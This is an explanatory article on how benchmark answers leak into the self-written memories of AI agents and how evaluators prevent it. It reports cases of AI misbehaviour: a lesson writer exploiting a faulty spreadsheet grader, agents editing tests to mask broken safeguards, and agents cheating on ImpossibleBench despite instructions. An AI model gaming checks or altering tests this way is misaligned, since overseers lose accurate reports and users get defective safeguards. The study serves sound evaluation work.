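# How test answers leak into an AI agent's reusable memory, and how the leak is prevented

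## Agents that learn by writing lessons to themselves

An AI agent is a program that uses a large language model to work through a task in steps. At each step it runs a command, clicks a link or calls another program, then reads the result and picks the next step. Its behavior depends on the model's weights, which are the numbers set by training, and on the text the model is given, which contains the task, the instructions and any notes from earlier work. Ordinary machine learning changes the weights. Since 2023 researchers have also built agents that improve by changing the notes while the weights stay fixed. After a task, a model writes down what to do differently next time, and the agent reads that advice on later tasks. The accumulated text, sometimes with code, is the agent's memory.

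Agents that write lessons to themselves can improve without retraining. *ExpeL* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2023) points out that retraining a model for each kind of task is expensive and may weaken its general abilities, and that outsiders cannot do it when a company sells access to a model but withholds the weights. *EvoSkill v2* (Huang, Nama and Alzubi, 2026) stresses that a person can also read notes in plain language, dispute them and give them unchanged to a different agent. *Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) raised an agent's average score on AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in simulated everyday apps, from 42.4% to 59.4% without changing the weights.

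In that run, the component that wrote the lessons could see the correct answers to the training tasks. The test tasks were different, so the score alone is no reason to suspect a leak. But a model that has seen an answer can copy it into the notes, and the note format doesn't prevent this. A higher score may then come from a better way of working or from answers the agent read in advance.

### The learning loop

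The learning methods compared in *Beyond Endpoint Performance* (2026) all follow one cycle: attempt a task, observe feedback, update the stored text, use it on the next task. The *solver* is the agent that attempts the tasks. The *verifier* is the set of tests, the grader or the judge that decides whether an attempt succeeded. The *lesson writer* is the model or agent that reads the attempt and the feedback and edits the memory; papers also call it a reflector, evolver, optimizer or proposer. One turn of the cycle is

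M(t+1) = W(M(t), task, trace, feedback)

M(t) is the memory available to the solver on task t, and M(t+1) is the memory available on the next task. W is the lesson writer, together with any code that merges its output into the memory. The *task* is the instruction that the solver received. The *trace* is the step-by-step record of the attempt, including every tool call and its output. The *feedback* is the information the lesson writer receives about the result. It may be a single pass or fail, an error message, a list of wrong cells in a spreadsheet, or the *gold solution*, the reference answer that the benchmark treats as correct. The weights do not appear in the formula because they do not change. *DeepEdu-F* (2026), a framework for educational agents, includes a second equation that sets the weights after each update equal to the weights before it.

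*Hippo* (Song, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of this loop from WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on working copies of websites, including GitLab, where programmers manage projects. One task asked the agent to create a private project and add two colleagues to it. The solver succeeded in one attempt out of eight. In the failed attempts, it could mistake a documentation link, labelled as an invitation to team members, for the link to the membership page. The lesson writer recorded this distinction, the right procedure, and a reminder to check the finished member list. The solver then read this lesson on four similar tasks and passed all eight attempts at each, whereas it had passed none without memory.

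W takes many forms. The simplest adds each new lesson to the end of the memory, which *When Should Agents Remember?* (2026) treats as a common baseline. In ExpeL, the lesson writer can add a rule, edit one, or vote it up or down. A new rule starts with a count of two, and the system deletes it when the count reaches zero. Zhang and colleagues divide the work between a Reflector, which draws lessons from the trace, and a Curator, which turns them into short entries that ordinary code merges into the memory. They had observed a run in which a model rewrote the whole memory at each step. A single update shrank the memory from 18,282 tokens (word fragments) to 122, and accuracy fell from 66.7% to 57.1%, below the 63.7% that the agent reached with no memory.

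Much of an agent's memory can rest on little evidence. In the system described in *How Much Should an Agent Remember?* (2026), the agent's own model writes one to three short lessons after each attempt. With one model, 147 attempts produced 290 lessons, which the system merged into 191 guidelines. Of these, 144 came from a single lesson each, so no lesson from another attempt had confirmed them.

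For later tasks, some systems put the whole memory into the solver's instructions, and others retrieve the entries that most resemble the new task. Either way, the text serves as advice, because a language model still decides each step, as *Compiling Agent Traces into Typed Workflows for Cheaper and Faster Execution* (2026) observes of several such systems. The solver normally has no access to the gold solution. In Hippo's WebArena runs, for example, the judge sees the reference answer, while the solver gets only selected lessons from past tasks. The memory is therefore the route by which an answer can reach the solver, and W is where the answer is either left out or passed on.

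### A method and an answer

Suppose a task asks how much an online shop refunded in March, and the gold solution is $1,284.50. The solver read only the first page of results and got the sum wrong. A useful lesson (both of these are invented) would be:

> For a total over a period, set the date filter to the whole period, open every page of results and add up the rows before answering.

A leaked one might be:

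> For refund totals, check that the figure comes to $1,284.50 before answering.

Both sound like general advice, but only the first would help with April. A lesson can leak the answer without containing the number. "Leave out order 1187 when adding refunds" would also leak it if the expected total happened to omit that order.

*Answer leakage* means storing content in an agent's memory that reveals one task's answer or tests, or is tailored to them, instead of describing a method. A lesson writer can read the gold solution to find out what went wrong, and a trace can be full of task-specific values, but leakage occurs only if such content is stored in memory. In *SKILLREVISE* (2026), a method for repairing an agent's instruction files, the lesson writer may likewise use the task, the trace and the verifier's messages during the current repair, but may keep only reusable guidance for later.

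In one SKILLREVISE case, the verifier failed a web shop because its checkout took 916 milliseconds and the limit was 800. The repaired instructions have the agent look up the project's own timing thresholds and measure against them. A rule that every checkout must finish in 800 milliseconds would have copied one task's test into the instructions.

### From retries to shared memory

*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) set the pattern by having a model write a short reflection on what went wrong after a failed attempt, which the solver read before trying the same task again. The memory usually held one to three reflections. On AlfWorld, a set of text-based household tasks, the agent completed 130 of 134 tasks over repeated trials. *ExpeL* (Zhao and colleagues, 2023) used Reflexion's retries to gather experience on training tasks, then drew general rules from it and gave the solver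 one attempt at each unseen task. *Agent Workflow Memory* (Wang, Mao and colleagues, 2024) stored routines for using websites, with placeholders for the values specific to the original task. *ReasoningBank* (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) drew lessons from both failures and successes, and used a model's judgment of the outcome instead of gold solutions. In the same year, Zhang and colleagues introduced *playbooks*, which are long itemized collections of strategies, and the AI company Anthropic introduced *skills*, which are folders containing an instruction file, and sometimes scripts, that an agent opens when a task matches the skill's description. Other coding agents have since adopted the skills format, including OpenAI's Codex and GitHub Copilot, and in 2026 systems such as EvoSkill v2 and SKILLREVISE write or revise these files automatically.

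Reflexion kept its lessons for retries of the same task, while ExpeL, Agent Workflow Memory, ReasoningBank and the playbooks apply theirs to other tasks. Skill files can be used either way. Huang and colleagues test their skill files on tasks that the lesson writer has never seen. In its main experiments, SKILLREVISE repairs a skill on a task for up to three rounds and scores it on that same task. Measured this way, SKILLREVISE raised the number of solved tasks from 31 to 53 out of 86.

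Leakage does different damage in the two settings. When an agent uses its memory to retry the same task, it can pass by copying a stored answer, and the improved score then measures only the copying. Shinn and colleagues raised a related objection to earlier coding systems. They argued that these systems could not claim a single-attempt score because they used the real test cases while debugging. Their programming agent writes its own tests.

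When an agent uses its memory for other tasks, a stored answer may be useless or misleading. It can also raise the score on a *sibling task*, one built from the same template, source file or procedure as a task already seen. WebArena contains many siblings because its makers built several tasks from the same template. Wang and colleagues recognized that a routine from one task would help with the others from its template, so they also ran a test with a single task per template. Their agent solved 33.2% of those tasks, against 20.5% for a comparable agent without the stored routines, which suggests that at least some of what it had learned also helped with tasks from other templates.

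### Training, validation and held-out tasks

To test whether lessons carry over to new tasks, researchers divide the tasks before the lesson writer starts. The lesson writer learns from the *training tasks* by reading the solver's attempts, the feedback and, in some systems, the gold solutions. *Validation tasks* help to choose between versions of the memory. SkillOpt, which Huang and colleagues compare with their own system, keeps an edit only if it raises the validation score. *Held-out tasks* are for the final measurement, and the lesson writer never receives their attempts, answers or scores.

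A validation score is weaker evidence than a held-out score, even when the lesson writer has never read a validation task. Each decision to keep or drop an edit based on the validation score adds a little information about those tasks to the memory, and after many decisions the memory can overfit to them. Training scores are weaker still. In two of Huang and colleagues' runs, training scores rose far more than validation scores. They attributed the gap to rules that fitted the training tasks but did not generalize.

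Related tasks have to go in the same set. For SpreadsheetBench v2, a benchmark of edits to Excel workbooks, Huang and colleagues used 57 training, 57 validation and 104 held-out tasks, and kept tasks together if they shared a reference workbook, a family of formulas or a template folder. A random split could have put one related task in training and another among the held-out tasks, and the lesson writer would then have had an answer to the held-out task without seeing it.

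Some experiments have no fixed training and test sets. *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers* (2026) classes ExpeL as *offline*, because it learns before it is tested, and ReasoningBank as *online*, because it learns as tasks arrive. In an online run, the solver attempts each task before the lesson writer receives the result, so the first attempt is a fair test of that task. After that, the task is training material, and its lessons may leak answers to sibling tasks later in the stream. One remedy, used in *Beyond Endpoint Performance*, is to pause at intervals and test a copy of the memory on held-out tasks.

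### What answer leakage is not

Four other problems can look like answer leakage in the scores or have similar names. The most familiar is contamination of the pretraining data. If a benchmark's answers were on the web pages that a model learned from, they are stored in its weights and can raise its score with or without a memory. SKILLREVISE distinguishes this from the leakage it audits. Emptying the memory removes leaked answers but does not remove contamination. Contamination can also cause leakage, because a lesson writer may write down an answer it learned in pretraining. That entry is a leak even if the verifier disclosed nothing.

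In a memory poisoning attack, someone plants text in the memory to steer the agent. Leakage requires no attacker, because it can happen when the lesson writer does its normal job with feedback that the developer chose to supply. *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway* (2026), on errors in memories that agents write for themselves, says that contamination in general requires no attacker and that a defence aimed at an adversary does not limit it. For example, a check on who wrote each entry would let every leaked lesson through, because the agent's own lesson writer wrote them all.

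A lesson can also be false without containing any answer. According to Song and colleagues, this happens when the solver reaches the right result by bad reasoning and the lesson writer stores that reasoning. In their long run on coding tasks, Agent Workflow Memory and ReasoningBank helped at first but later did worse than no memory. Their explanations are that new entries crowded out useful ones and that wrong rules kept coming back. Neither involves a stored answer, so a falling score doesn't prove leakage. A leaked lesson may be true of the task it came from, but some lessons are both leaked and false. In an earlier Hippo experiment on WebArena, for example, one lesson turned a single task's "N/A" into advice for tasks with real answers.

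Exploiting a faulty grader is the hardest of the four to tell apart, because it too raises the score without better work. An earlier version of EvoSkill was set to maximize its score on SpreadsheetBench v2. The grader compared the value saved beside each formula with the expected one but never recalculated the formula. The lesson writer found this defect and wrote a skill instructing the agent to repair the formula text and never recalculate. This is a *shortcut*, a rule that raises the score through a pattern in the benchmark instead of by doing the task. The skill contained no task's answer, and it could work equally well on held-out tasks because the same grader marked them. Keeping tasks away from the lesson writer doesn't prevent this, so Huang and colleagues had to repair the grader, which now recalculates every formula before comparing the results.

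## How a test answer becomes a general lesson

In WebArena's task 168, the agent must find which GitLab repositories the user has contributed to that have more than 100 stars (people star projects they like). The gold solution is "N/A" because there are none. An early version of Hippo learned from this task and then failed three related ones. Song and colleagues published the answer, the stored lesson and the later results, so readers can trace the leak from start to finish.

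### How Hippo writes a lesson

Hippo has the solver attempt each task eight times with the same memory. A judge then reads each attempt and labels it a failure, a genuine success or a fluke. A fluke is an attempt that the verifier accepted although the solver had not done the work to support its answer. The same language model serves as solver, judge and lesson writer in each run, and Song and colleagues warn that shared blind spots may let wrong or overly general lessons survive.

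The model writes each lesson in two stages. It first writes a short reflection on each failure or fluke, using the trace and the judge's diagnosis. It then compares all eight attempts and writes one lesson for the task, reading the full traces of the genuine successes but only the diagnoses and reflections for the rest. If all eight attempts are genuine successes, Hippo writes nothing. Otherwise it checks the new lesson against similar ones in memory, discards duplicates and replaces outdated entries. When a later task arrives, Hippo retrieves the five most similar lessons, and the model picks at most one to give the solver as an optional hint.

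On WebArena, the current version divides the information like this:

| Component | What it receives | Access to the gold solution |
|---|---|---|
| Judge | Task, trace, final answer, official result, gold solution | Direct |
| Writer of reflections | One trace, with the judge's label and diagnosis | Whatever the diagnosis repeats |
| Writer of lessons | Results and diagnoses for all eight attempts, with reflections or successful traces | Whatever the diagnoses repeat |
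| Solver | The new task and, at most, one past lesson | Whatever the lesson contains |

In the early version, the lesson writer could also read the gold solution itself.

### One answer, three failed tasks

After task 168, the early version stored a lesson to return N/A if no repository exceeded the threshold. Tasks 169, 170 and 171 are related questions, but their correct answers are repository names. Hippo retrieved the lesson for each of them, the solver returned N/A, and all 24 attempts failed.

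Taken literally, the advice is correct, since N/A is the right answer if no repository has enough stars. But the lesson doesn't tell the solver how to check whether that is the case. A solver that opens the wrong list or stops after the first page will see no qualifying repository and can answer N/A without looking further. The solver may have skipped the check or done it badly, but we can't tell because Song and colleagues report the answers and not the steps behind them.

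A later version produced a different lesson from the same task: open Projects, select Yours, sort by Most stars and verify the star counts. With this lesson, the solver passed all eight attempts at tasks 169, 170 and 171, and all eight at another related task, 172. The procedure leads to N/A if no repository qualifies and to a name if one does, so it works in either case.

Two changes could each have contributed to the improvement. The later version withheld the gold solution from the lesson writer, and it also kept flukes out of the successes the writer learned from. If only the gold solution were withheld, the writer might still learn from a fluke's trace that stopping early and answering N/A, or nothing at all, was enough to pass. Removing only the flukes would still let the writer copy the answer from the gold solution. Song and colleagues therefore say that the comparison does not isolate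 the judge's contribution. They also say that it does not evaluate the current version of Hippo. Separating the effects of the two changes would require runs with only one of them.

The leak was discovered because it lowered the score. If the gold solutions to tasks 169 to 171 had also been N/A, the same lesson would have produced 24 passes and looked like successful learning.

### An answer that returns through the diagnosis

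Even if the lesson writer isn't shown the gold solution, the answer can still reach it through the judge, which reads the gold solution and explains the solver's failures to the writer. In a task about spending on home decoration, the solver answered $260.69 and the gold solution was $265.69. The judge wrote in its diagnosis that the solver had left out the item's $5 share of the shipping, and that adding it gave the required $265.69.

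That diagnosis came from a run without memory, and Hippo built no lesson from it. Hippo did build one from this kind of feedback on an earlier shopping task, which asked how much the user had spent on food-related shopping in March 2023. All eight attempts failed. According to the diagnoses, the solver had ignored shipping and missed a cake topper, which counted as food-related in the gold solution. Hippo's lesson for questions about spending by category was to open every order in the period, count accessories and supplies as well as consumables, and add each item's share of the shipping. The lesson contained no product names or amounts.

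Hippo later retrieved this lesson for the home decoration task. Without memory, the solver had answered $260.69 in all eight attempts and failed each time. With the lesson, it answered $265.69 in all eight and passed each time. The lesson did not help on another task, where the solver again divided the shipping equally between items and the verifier rejected the total in all eight attempts.

This lesson is harder to classify than the N/A advice. It describes a procedure that worked on a task with a different answer, but a solver can't tell from a question about home decoration spending whether to include shipping. The solver's original answer was based on a reasonable reading, and Hippo could learn the benchmark's preferred reading only because the judge had compared the solver's total with the gold solution. Song and colleagues acknowledge that the diagnoses supply corrections informed by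 the reference answer, which is more than a pass or fail would give. The jump from zero to eight therefore measures, at least in part, how well Hippo learned WebArena's counting conventions.

But access to gold solutions does not guarantee a gain. Song and colleagues gave Agent Workflow Memory and ReasoningBank the same access while those systems built their memories. With the model GPT-5.6 Sol, the two systems scored 64.0% and 64.4% on WebArena, compared with 64.2% without memory and 72.9% for Hippo. Hippo also helped without access to answers. It raised the same model's score from 81.5% to 88.5% on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of bug reports from real software projects. The judge there has to estimate success from the trace and the proposed patch, without the reference patch or the official result.

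### Lucky successes

Hippo uses a judge on WebArena even though the official result is already known, because the verifier sometimes accepts attempts that solved nothing. In one recorded attempt, the solver looked at a list of projects and saw none with more than 100 stars. It noted that it still had to inspect the user's contributions, then stopped after a single action without giving an answer. The gold solution was N/A, and the verifier accepted the blank answer as a match. The judge labelled the attempt a fluke because the solver never finished the check.

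If a lesson writer is given only the fact that this attempt passed, it will treat the trace as an example to follow, and the obvious lesson is to stop early. Song and colleagues looked for such cases among 7,937 attempts that the verifier had accepted, and the judge flagged 412 of them, about 5%, as lucky. The gold solution contained N/A in 193 of the flagged attempts, and in 192 of those the solver had given no final answer. Lucky passes were most common on WebArena's map site, where the judge flagged 140 of 999 accepted attempts.

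These counts depend on the judge, so two people checked a sample of 200 accepted attempts, half of them flagged. They agreed with each other on 195. Excluding the five disagreements and one inconclusive case, the judge matched their verdict on 183 of the remaining 194 attempts (94.3%). Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.89. The annotators confirmed 86 of the 94 flagged attempts in this set. Agreement was lowest on the map site, at 84.6%, where the judge also raised the most flags.

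The audit also suggests that the judge missed some lucky successes. The judge labels an attempt genuine when the evidence is ambiguous, and the annotators found three lucky successes among the 100 attempts it had labeled genuine. At that rate, the other 7,525 accepted attempts would include more than 200 others. An estimate from three cases is rough, but it suggests that 412 is more likely too low than too high.

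To find out what the judge contributes, Song and colleagues replaced it with the verifier's plain pass or fail. Success rates fell on all five WebArena sites, by 1.8 percentage points on Reddit and the shop's administration pages, 3.5 on GitLab and the shop itself, and 8.5 on the map site. They link the large drop on the map site to its many N/A answers. They may be right, but among the flagged attempts, the shop had more gold solutions containing N/A (83) than the map site (56).

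The drop cannot all be attributed to lucky successes, because removing the judge also removed its diagnoses, including those that use the gold solution to explain ordinary failures. Some of the lost points may have come from no longer excluding lucky successes and some from losing explanations like the one about shipping, but the experiment measures only the combined effect.

### Why one case turns into a rule

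The survey *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) lists over-generalization among the main risks of memories that agents write by reflecting on their own work. One reason is that many rules fit a single task equally well, so any rule drawn from it goes beyond the evidence. "Answer N/A", "answer N/A if nothing turns up on the first page" and "sort the list by stars and check the counts" all give the correct result on task 168. Only a task with a different answer can show which rule is worth keeping.

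More attempts at the same task do not provide that evidence. Every correct attempt at task 168 ends in N/A or in a blank that the verifier treats as N/A, so a writer that compares the passes with the failures will find that the answer perfectly distinguishes them. Repeated attempts can show that a particular click was a mistake, but because the correct answer never varies, they cannot show that it applies only to this task.

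Comparing attempts does help with other accidents of a single attempt. Song and colleagues had Hippo summarize each attempt separately and add the summaries to memory. The solver then succeeded on 61.3% of WebArena attempts, compared with 64.2% without memory. When Hippo compared the attempts before writing, the solver succeeded on 70.1%. The two memories may also have differed in the number and length of their entries, so the comparison may not account for the whole difference.

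The same kind of overreach appears in skill files. In *Do Self-Evolving Skills Generalize to Held-Out Tasks?*, Piao, Wang and Chen (2026) followed a skill as the SkillOpt system revised it on a benchmark of biomedical programming tasks. The skill contained an instruction to create a summary file when a task required one. In the ninth round, SkillOpt changed this to creating one for every task. The training score rose by five points and the score on held-out tasks fell by five. Five points is no more than a couple of tasks on a benchmark this small, but the edit clearly fixed the failures SkillOpt was responding to by dropping the condition that had kept the rule correct elsewhere. Piao and colleagues found similar rules in other skills that carried over badly, including one that relied on every task having particular column names.

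When the lesson writer can see the gold solution, that solution is also the shortest explanation of why an attempt passed or failed. Hippo's prompts ask for at most one reflection per attempt and one lesson per task. To describe the search for task 168, the writer has to work out from long traces which steps mattered, then name a page, a tab, a sort order and a final check. "Return N/A" explains the same results in two words. Nobody has measured how strongly lesson writers prefer the shorter explanation, so this argument is based on how the task is set up, though it is consistent with the first lesson Hippo stored.

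Many systems then reward the copied answer by testing a revision on the tasks that prompted it. Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, describes a system that rewrites an agent's instructions for work such as contract review. After applying an edit, the system keeps it only if

R(S ⊕ p) ≥ R(S)

Here S is the current set of instructions, p is the proposed edit, S ⊕ p is the edited version, and R is the pass rate on the training cases. Other things being equal, this condition favors leaked answers, because an edit that contains the answers to those cases will meet it easily, while an edit that contains a sound method will meet it only if the solver also carries out the method well. Wahi runs automatic checks and a review by another model before applying the condition, and it raises a warning when the training score rises and the held-out score does not.

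Optimizing an agent's output to match an answer key can damage good rules. In one of Wahi's runs, a reference label was wrong, and the optimizer deleted correct compliance rules to make its output match it.

Piao and colleagues measured how much of the improvement on training tasks carries over to new ones. They ran six methods of producing skills on six benchmarks, using the same model throughout, and 21 of the 36 resulting skills improved performance on their training tasks. On held-out tasks, only five of those 21 kept the whole gain, thirteen kept part of it, and three kept none. The experiment does not separate leaked answers from other overfitting, so the lost gains cannot all be attributed to leakage.

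Rerunning tasks cannot fully explain the leak, because Hippo, at least in its published form, stores a lesson for later tasks without first trying it on the task it came from. A writer that can see the answer may store it even when there is no rerun to reward it.

Taking information away from the writer creates the opposite problem: without enough evidence to explain a failure, it may write a confident explanation anyway. In *Honest Lying*, Dixit, Kamal and Oates (2026) examined old Reflexion logs in which the agent learned only whether it had passed or failed a household task. They picked out 16 tasks on which it kept writing nearly the same reflection. None of the 121 reflections on these tasks named the object that the task was about. In one task, the agent had to cool a mug and put it in a coffee machine, but 14 reflections in a row discussed a tomato and a microwave. The logs come from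 GPT-3.5, a model several generations old. The newer GPT-4o mini named the right object every time but still solved only two of the 16 tasks.

### Generalizing without a hidden answer

In Hippo's GitLab case, the writer saw an answer and also turned a single case into a rule. *The Memory Trap* (Liang, Fisac and colleagues, 2026) studied how agents generalize from single cases when they have no hidden gold solution to copy. The agents made legitimate repairs to outdated tests in small software projects, and the study examined how they later used their notes on this work.

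Each learning session began with a failing test. The code under test was a correct copy of an outside library, and the agent could not edit it. The project's history showed that the library's makers had changed its behavior on purpose, but the local test still expected the old behavior. The right repair was to update the test, though the instructions didn't tell the agent to do this. Over a series of sessions, the agent kept a note for its own future use. In a typical note, it wrote that the code was frozen and that the test should change whenever the two disagreed.

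Liang and colleagues then reversed the situation in 50 new cases, where the test was correct and the frozen code was broken. Each piece of code was a safeguard, such as an access check or a rule for how long to keep records. The right response was to leave the test failing and report the problem. An agent *masked* the defect if it changed the test so that the test no longer caught it. To detect masking, the researchers ran the final test against the broken code in a clean directory.

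Each agent faced these cases in a fresh session, with no memory, with the raw transcripts of its earlier repairs, or with the note it had written about them. The transcripts matter because they preserve the circumstances of each repair. If H is the history of the sessions and m is the stored memory, let sc(H) be the situations in which the history supports the procedure, and sc(m) the situations that the memory covers as worded. The agent has generalized too far while writing if

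sc(m) \ sc(H) ≠ ∅

The note covers at least one situation that the history does not support. The repairs supported changing a test that had fallen behind a deliberate code change. A note to change the test whenever it disagrees with frozen code also covers every case in which the code is wrong. A raw transcript covers exactly the situations that the history supports (sc(m) = sc(H)), so an agent that misapplies the procedure from a transcript has generalized while reading it.

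After ten repair sessions, the agents masked the defect in the following shares of attempts:

| Claude model | No memory | Raw transcripts | Own note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 11.0% | 44.7% | 78.0% |
| Sonnet 5 | 3.2% | 0.8% | 82.3% |
| Opus 4.7 | 12.0% | 9.0% | 76.8% |
| Opus 4.8 | 5.0% | 1.0% | 41.2% |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 5.3% |

Each figure for notes comes from 600 attempts, but those attempts used only six separate notes per model. For Sonnet 5 and both Opus models, transcripts did not increase masking, while notes about the same repairs increased it many times over. For Sonnet 4.6, however, transcripts also led to much more masking, so part of its error arose in reading. Fable 5's figures are hard to interpret because a safety filter ended about 91% of its sessions with transcripts and 39% of those with notes, and the researchers counted the interrupted sessions as having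 no masking.

A single repair session was enough for the notes of Sonnet 4.6 and Sonnet 5 to lead to masking in 52.0% and 54.2% of attempts, respectively. For Opus 4.7, the rate rose from 10.5% after one session to 69.8% after five. The rate did not always rise with more sessions. For Opus 4.8, it reached 41.2% after ten sessions but was only 17.8% after fifteen, though this swing may partly reflect the small number of notes.

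One of the broken safeguards gave administrator rights, including the right to delete, to anyone with an unknown role. The five models masked this defect in none of 15 attempts without memory, but in 33 of 60 attempts with their notes. In one of the attempts with notes, Opus 4.7 recognized the security problem and wrote that it had fixed the test "per our usual pattern". In 79% of the masked tests across all cases, the models kept the original check and changed only the expected result so that the test passed only with the faulty behavior, the same kind of edit that had been right during the earlier repairs.

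The habit also spread to tasks that looked quite different. Liang and colleagues gave the same kind of notes to agents working on ImpossibleBench, a set of programming tasks whose tests contradict the specification, so an agent can pass only by cheating. The agents had explicit instructions not to modify the tests. Opus 4.8 cheated in 29% of runs without memory and 74% with its notes, while Sonnet 4.6's cheating rate rose by only four percentage points and Fable 5's by one.

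These experiments do not show how often such mistakes happen in ordinary use, because the researchers scripted the learning sessions and chose later tasks on which the remembered procedure was bound to be wrong. Five of the six models come from one company, although the sixth, OpenAI's GPT-5.6, behaved similarly, masking 96% of defects with notes and 36% without them. Notes differ from transcripts in length and form as well as scope, so the missing conditions may not explain all of the gap between them.

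In another of their experiments, users told an agent to skip confirmation during a minor chore, such as deleting an old to-do file, and the agent wrote a note about it. A model graded 599 of these notes on a five-level scale of how much they permitted, and rated 93% of them broader than the user's instruction. Yet the narrower notes were hardly safer. On later high-stakes tasks, agents took unsafe actions in 79% of attempts with notes from the three lowest levels and in 86% with notes from the highest level.

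## How much of the answer each kind of feedback reveals

A lesson writer can leak only the information it has, and much of that comes from feedback. Some verifiers return one number for a whole set of tasks, while others print the correct value beside the agent's wrong one.

### The levels of feedback

*HarnessOpt-Bench* (Ursekar, Shanker and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark in which a language model, called the optimizer, improves an agent's harness. The harness is everything around the agent's own model that shapes its behavior, including prompts, tools, memory and control code. The optimizer does the lesson writer's job. It can see the inputs, result and traces for each development task, but only an average score for the validation tasks. It cannot access the test tasks until it has submitted its final version. The optimizer's sandbox does not contain the held-out data, so these limits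 hold even if the model ignores its instructions. Only 7 of 180 runs requested any full traces, and most relied on the list of results per task.

Feedback in other systems reveals more or less of the answer. *SkillEvolBench* (Lei, Wan and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can turn experience into reusable skills. In one condition, a model writes the skill before anyone has attempted a task and never revises it. *VERSE* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes an optimizer that edits both an agent's harness and its own harness. After each round, the optimizer learns which validation tasks its latest edit fixed or broke, but it never sees the content of those tasks. On training tasks, it can also try out a draft edit and see which tests fail.

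| Feedback on the result | Example | What it can put into a lesson |
|---|---|---|
| None | Lei and colleagues: skills written before any attempt | Only what the model already knew |
| One score for many tasks | Ursekar and colleagues: validation tasks | Whether an edit helped overall |
| Pass or fail for each task | Wang and colleagues: VERSE's validation tasks | Which tasks an edit fixed or broke |
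| Names of failed tests | Wang and colleagues: VERSE's trial runs on training tasks | Any requirement that a name spells out |
| Failure messages with expected and actual values | SKILLREVISE: a checkout that took 916 milliseconds against a limit of 800 | The expected value |
| Source code of the tests | Liang and colleagues: sessions in which the agent edits a failing test | The inputs and expected values in the tests |
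| Gold solution | Song and colleagues: the early version of Hippo | The whole answer |

The order is only approximate, because the same feedback reveals more about some tasks than others. If a question has two possible answers, a single "fail" reveals the correct one. A test name such as `test_excludes_cancelled_refunds` reveals a rule without showing any code. In SkillEvolBench, some information from tests hidden from the solver still reaches the lesson writer, because those tests count toward the outcome score and the lesson writer receives outcome results.

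Wang and colleagues compare the kinds of feedback for VERSE by counting the possible messages in a round. With *m* validation tasks, a report of whether the score improved has two possible values, and a score has *m* + 1. A list that marks every task as fixed, broken or unchanged has up to 3^*m*. For VERSE's 50 validation tasks, these counts equal 1 bit, just under 6 bits and about 79 bits per round. VERSE lists at most 30 tasks, which lowers the last figure somewhat.

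### Answers in the test output

Developers may never decide to show the lesson writer an answer and still do so through the output of the tests. Suppose a task asks for a function that adds up a shop's refunds for a month. One test fails, and pytest, a common testing tool for Python, prints this (the example is invented):

```
>   assert refund_total(orders, "2023-03") == 1284.50
E   assert 1310.25 == 1284.5
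FAILED tests/test_refunds.py::test_march_total
```

The line marked `>` is the test's source code, and the line marked `E` compares the value the function returned, 1310.25, with the expected one. If the solver ran the test during its attempt, the trace now contains both lines.

The lesson writer can subtract one value from the other and see that the total is $25.75 too high. It looks through the orders, finds a refund of exactly that amount on order 1187, and writes:

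> When adding up refunds, leave out order 1187.

The next attempt passes. If the shop cancelled that refund, the useful lesson would be to count only completed refunds. But the writer can use the expected value to confirm the narrow rule by arithmetic, without finding out why the order doesn't count.

Here is the same message with the expected value redacted:

```
E   refund_total(orders, "2023-03") returned 1310.25
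E   expected value withheld
FAILED tests/test_refunds.py::test_march_total
```

The writer still learns that the function ran and returned a wrong number. The 1310.25 came from the solver's own code, so it reveals only that this total is wrong. To explain the failure, the writer has to read the function and the order data, where it may notice that the function adds cancelled refunds:

> Before adding up refunds, check the status of each one and count only those the shop completed.

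It may also guess wrong and blame, say, time zones at the end of the month. Only another attempt would show the mistake.

Redaction also has to cover the source line, because removing only the comparison would leave 1284.50 visible. *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026), which ran coding agents against a score on Quran recitation data, gives the general rule that failure reports may repeat the inputs and the agent's predictions but never the correct labels.

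### Answers in a diagnosis

A model that explains failures can pass on the answer in its own words, as Hippo's judge did with the missing $5 of shipping. *What Drives Interactive Improvement from Feedback?* (Cupiał, Pobłocki and colleagues, 2026) measured how much such explanations improve when the explaining model knows the answer. A student model gets up to ten attempts at a problem, and a teacher model comments on each failure. The teacher was told to point out the mistake without revealing the final answer. In the main experiments it had no access to the answer, partly because smaller models tend to give it away.

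In a separate comparison, teachers received either no answer, the final answer or the full solution. Four models from the Gemma 4 family took turns as student and teacher. Each figure below is the share of problems solved by a given attempt, averaged over attempts one to ten.

| Problems | No answer | Final answer | Full solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linguini (language puzzles) | 15.1% | 33.1% | – |
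| Omni-MATH (olympiad mathematics) | 42.8% | 47.5% | 47.1% |
| Codeforces (competitive programming) | 54.7% | – | 55.6% |
| ARC-AGI-1 (grid puzzles) | 30.3% | 32.8% | – |

On Linguini, showing the teacher the answer raised the share of problems students had solved by the tenth attempt from 19.5% to 46.3%. On Codeforces, where the teacher already saw how the student's program had failed, adding the reference solution improved results by less than a point. In mathematics, the full solution helped no more than the answer alone. Cupiał and colleagues conclude that extra information helps when it resolves something the teacher was unsure of. Showing the teacher more therefore doesn't guarantee a better diagnosis, but it does give the teacher more to leak.

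A separate language model checked the teachers' comments for leaks. It read the solution, the student's answer and the teacher's comment, then judged whether the teacher had revealed confidential information that made the problem trivial. It flagged at most 5% of the comments. Teachers without the answer leaked less often than teachers with it.

The audit covered only Omni-MATH and Linguini, and only one student model, Gemma 4 26B. It counted responses individually, but a student that fails repeatedly receives up to nine of them. If each had an independent 5% chance of leaking the answer, the chance of at least one leak in nine would be about 37%. That is a worst case, but it shows how a low rate per response can still expose the answer to a lesson writer that reads the whole exchange.

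The audit also doesn't show how often a leak would survive in memory, because the students retried the same problem and nobody stored the comments for later tasks. A comment can be harmless by the audit's standard and still make a bad lesson. In one ARC exchange, the student had to arrange four copies of a shape in a cross. The teacher specified the rotation of every copy, and the student's next attempt was correct. The teacher never printed the finished grid, but the rotations were most of the answer, and a lesson that stored them would apply to few other puzzles.

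### Small signals add up

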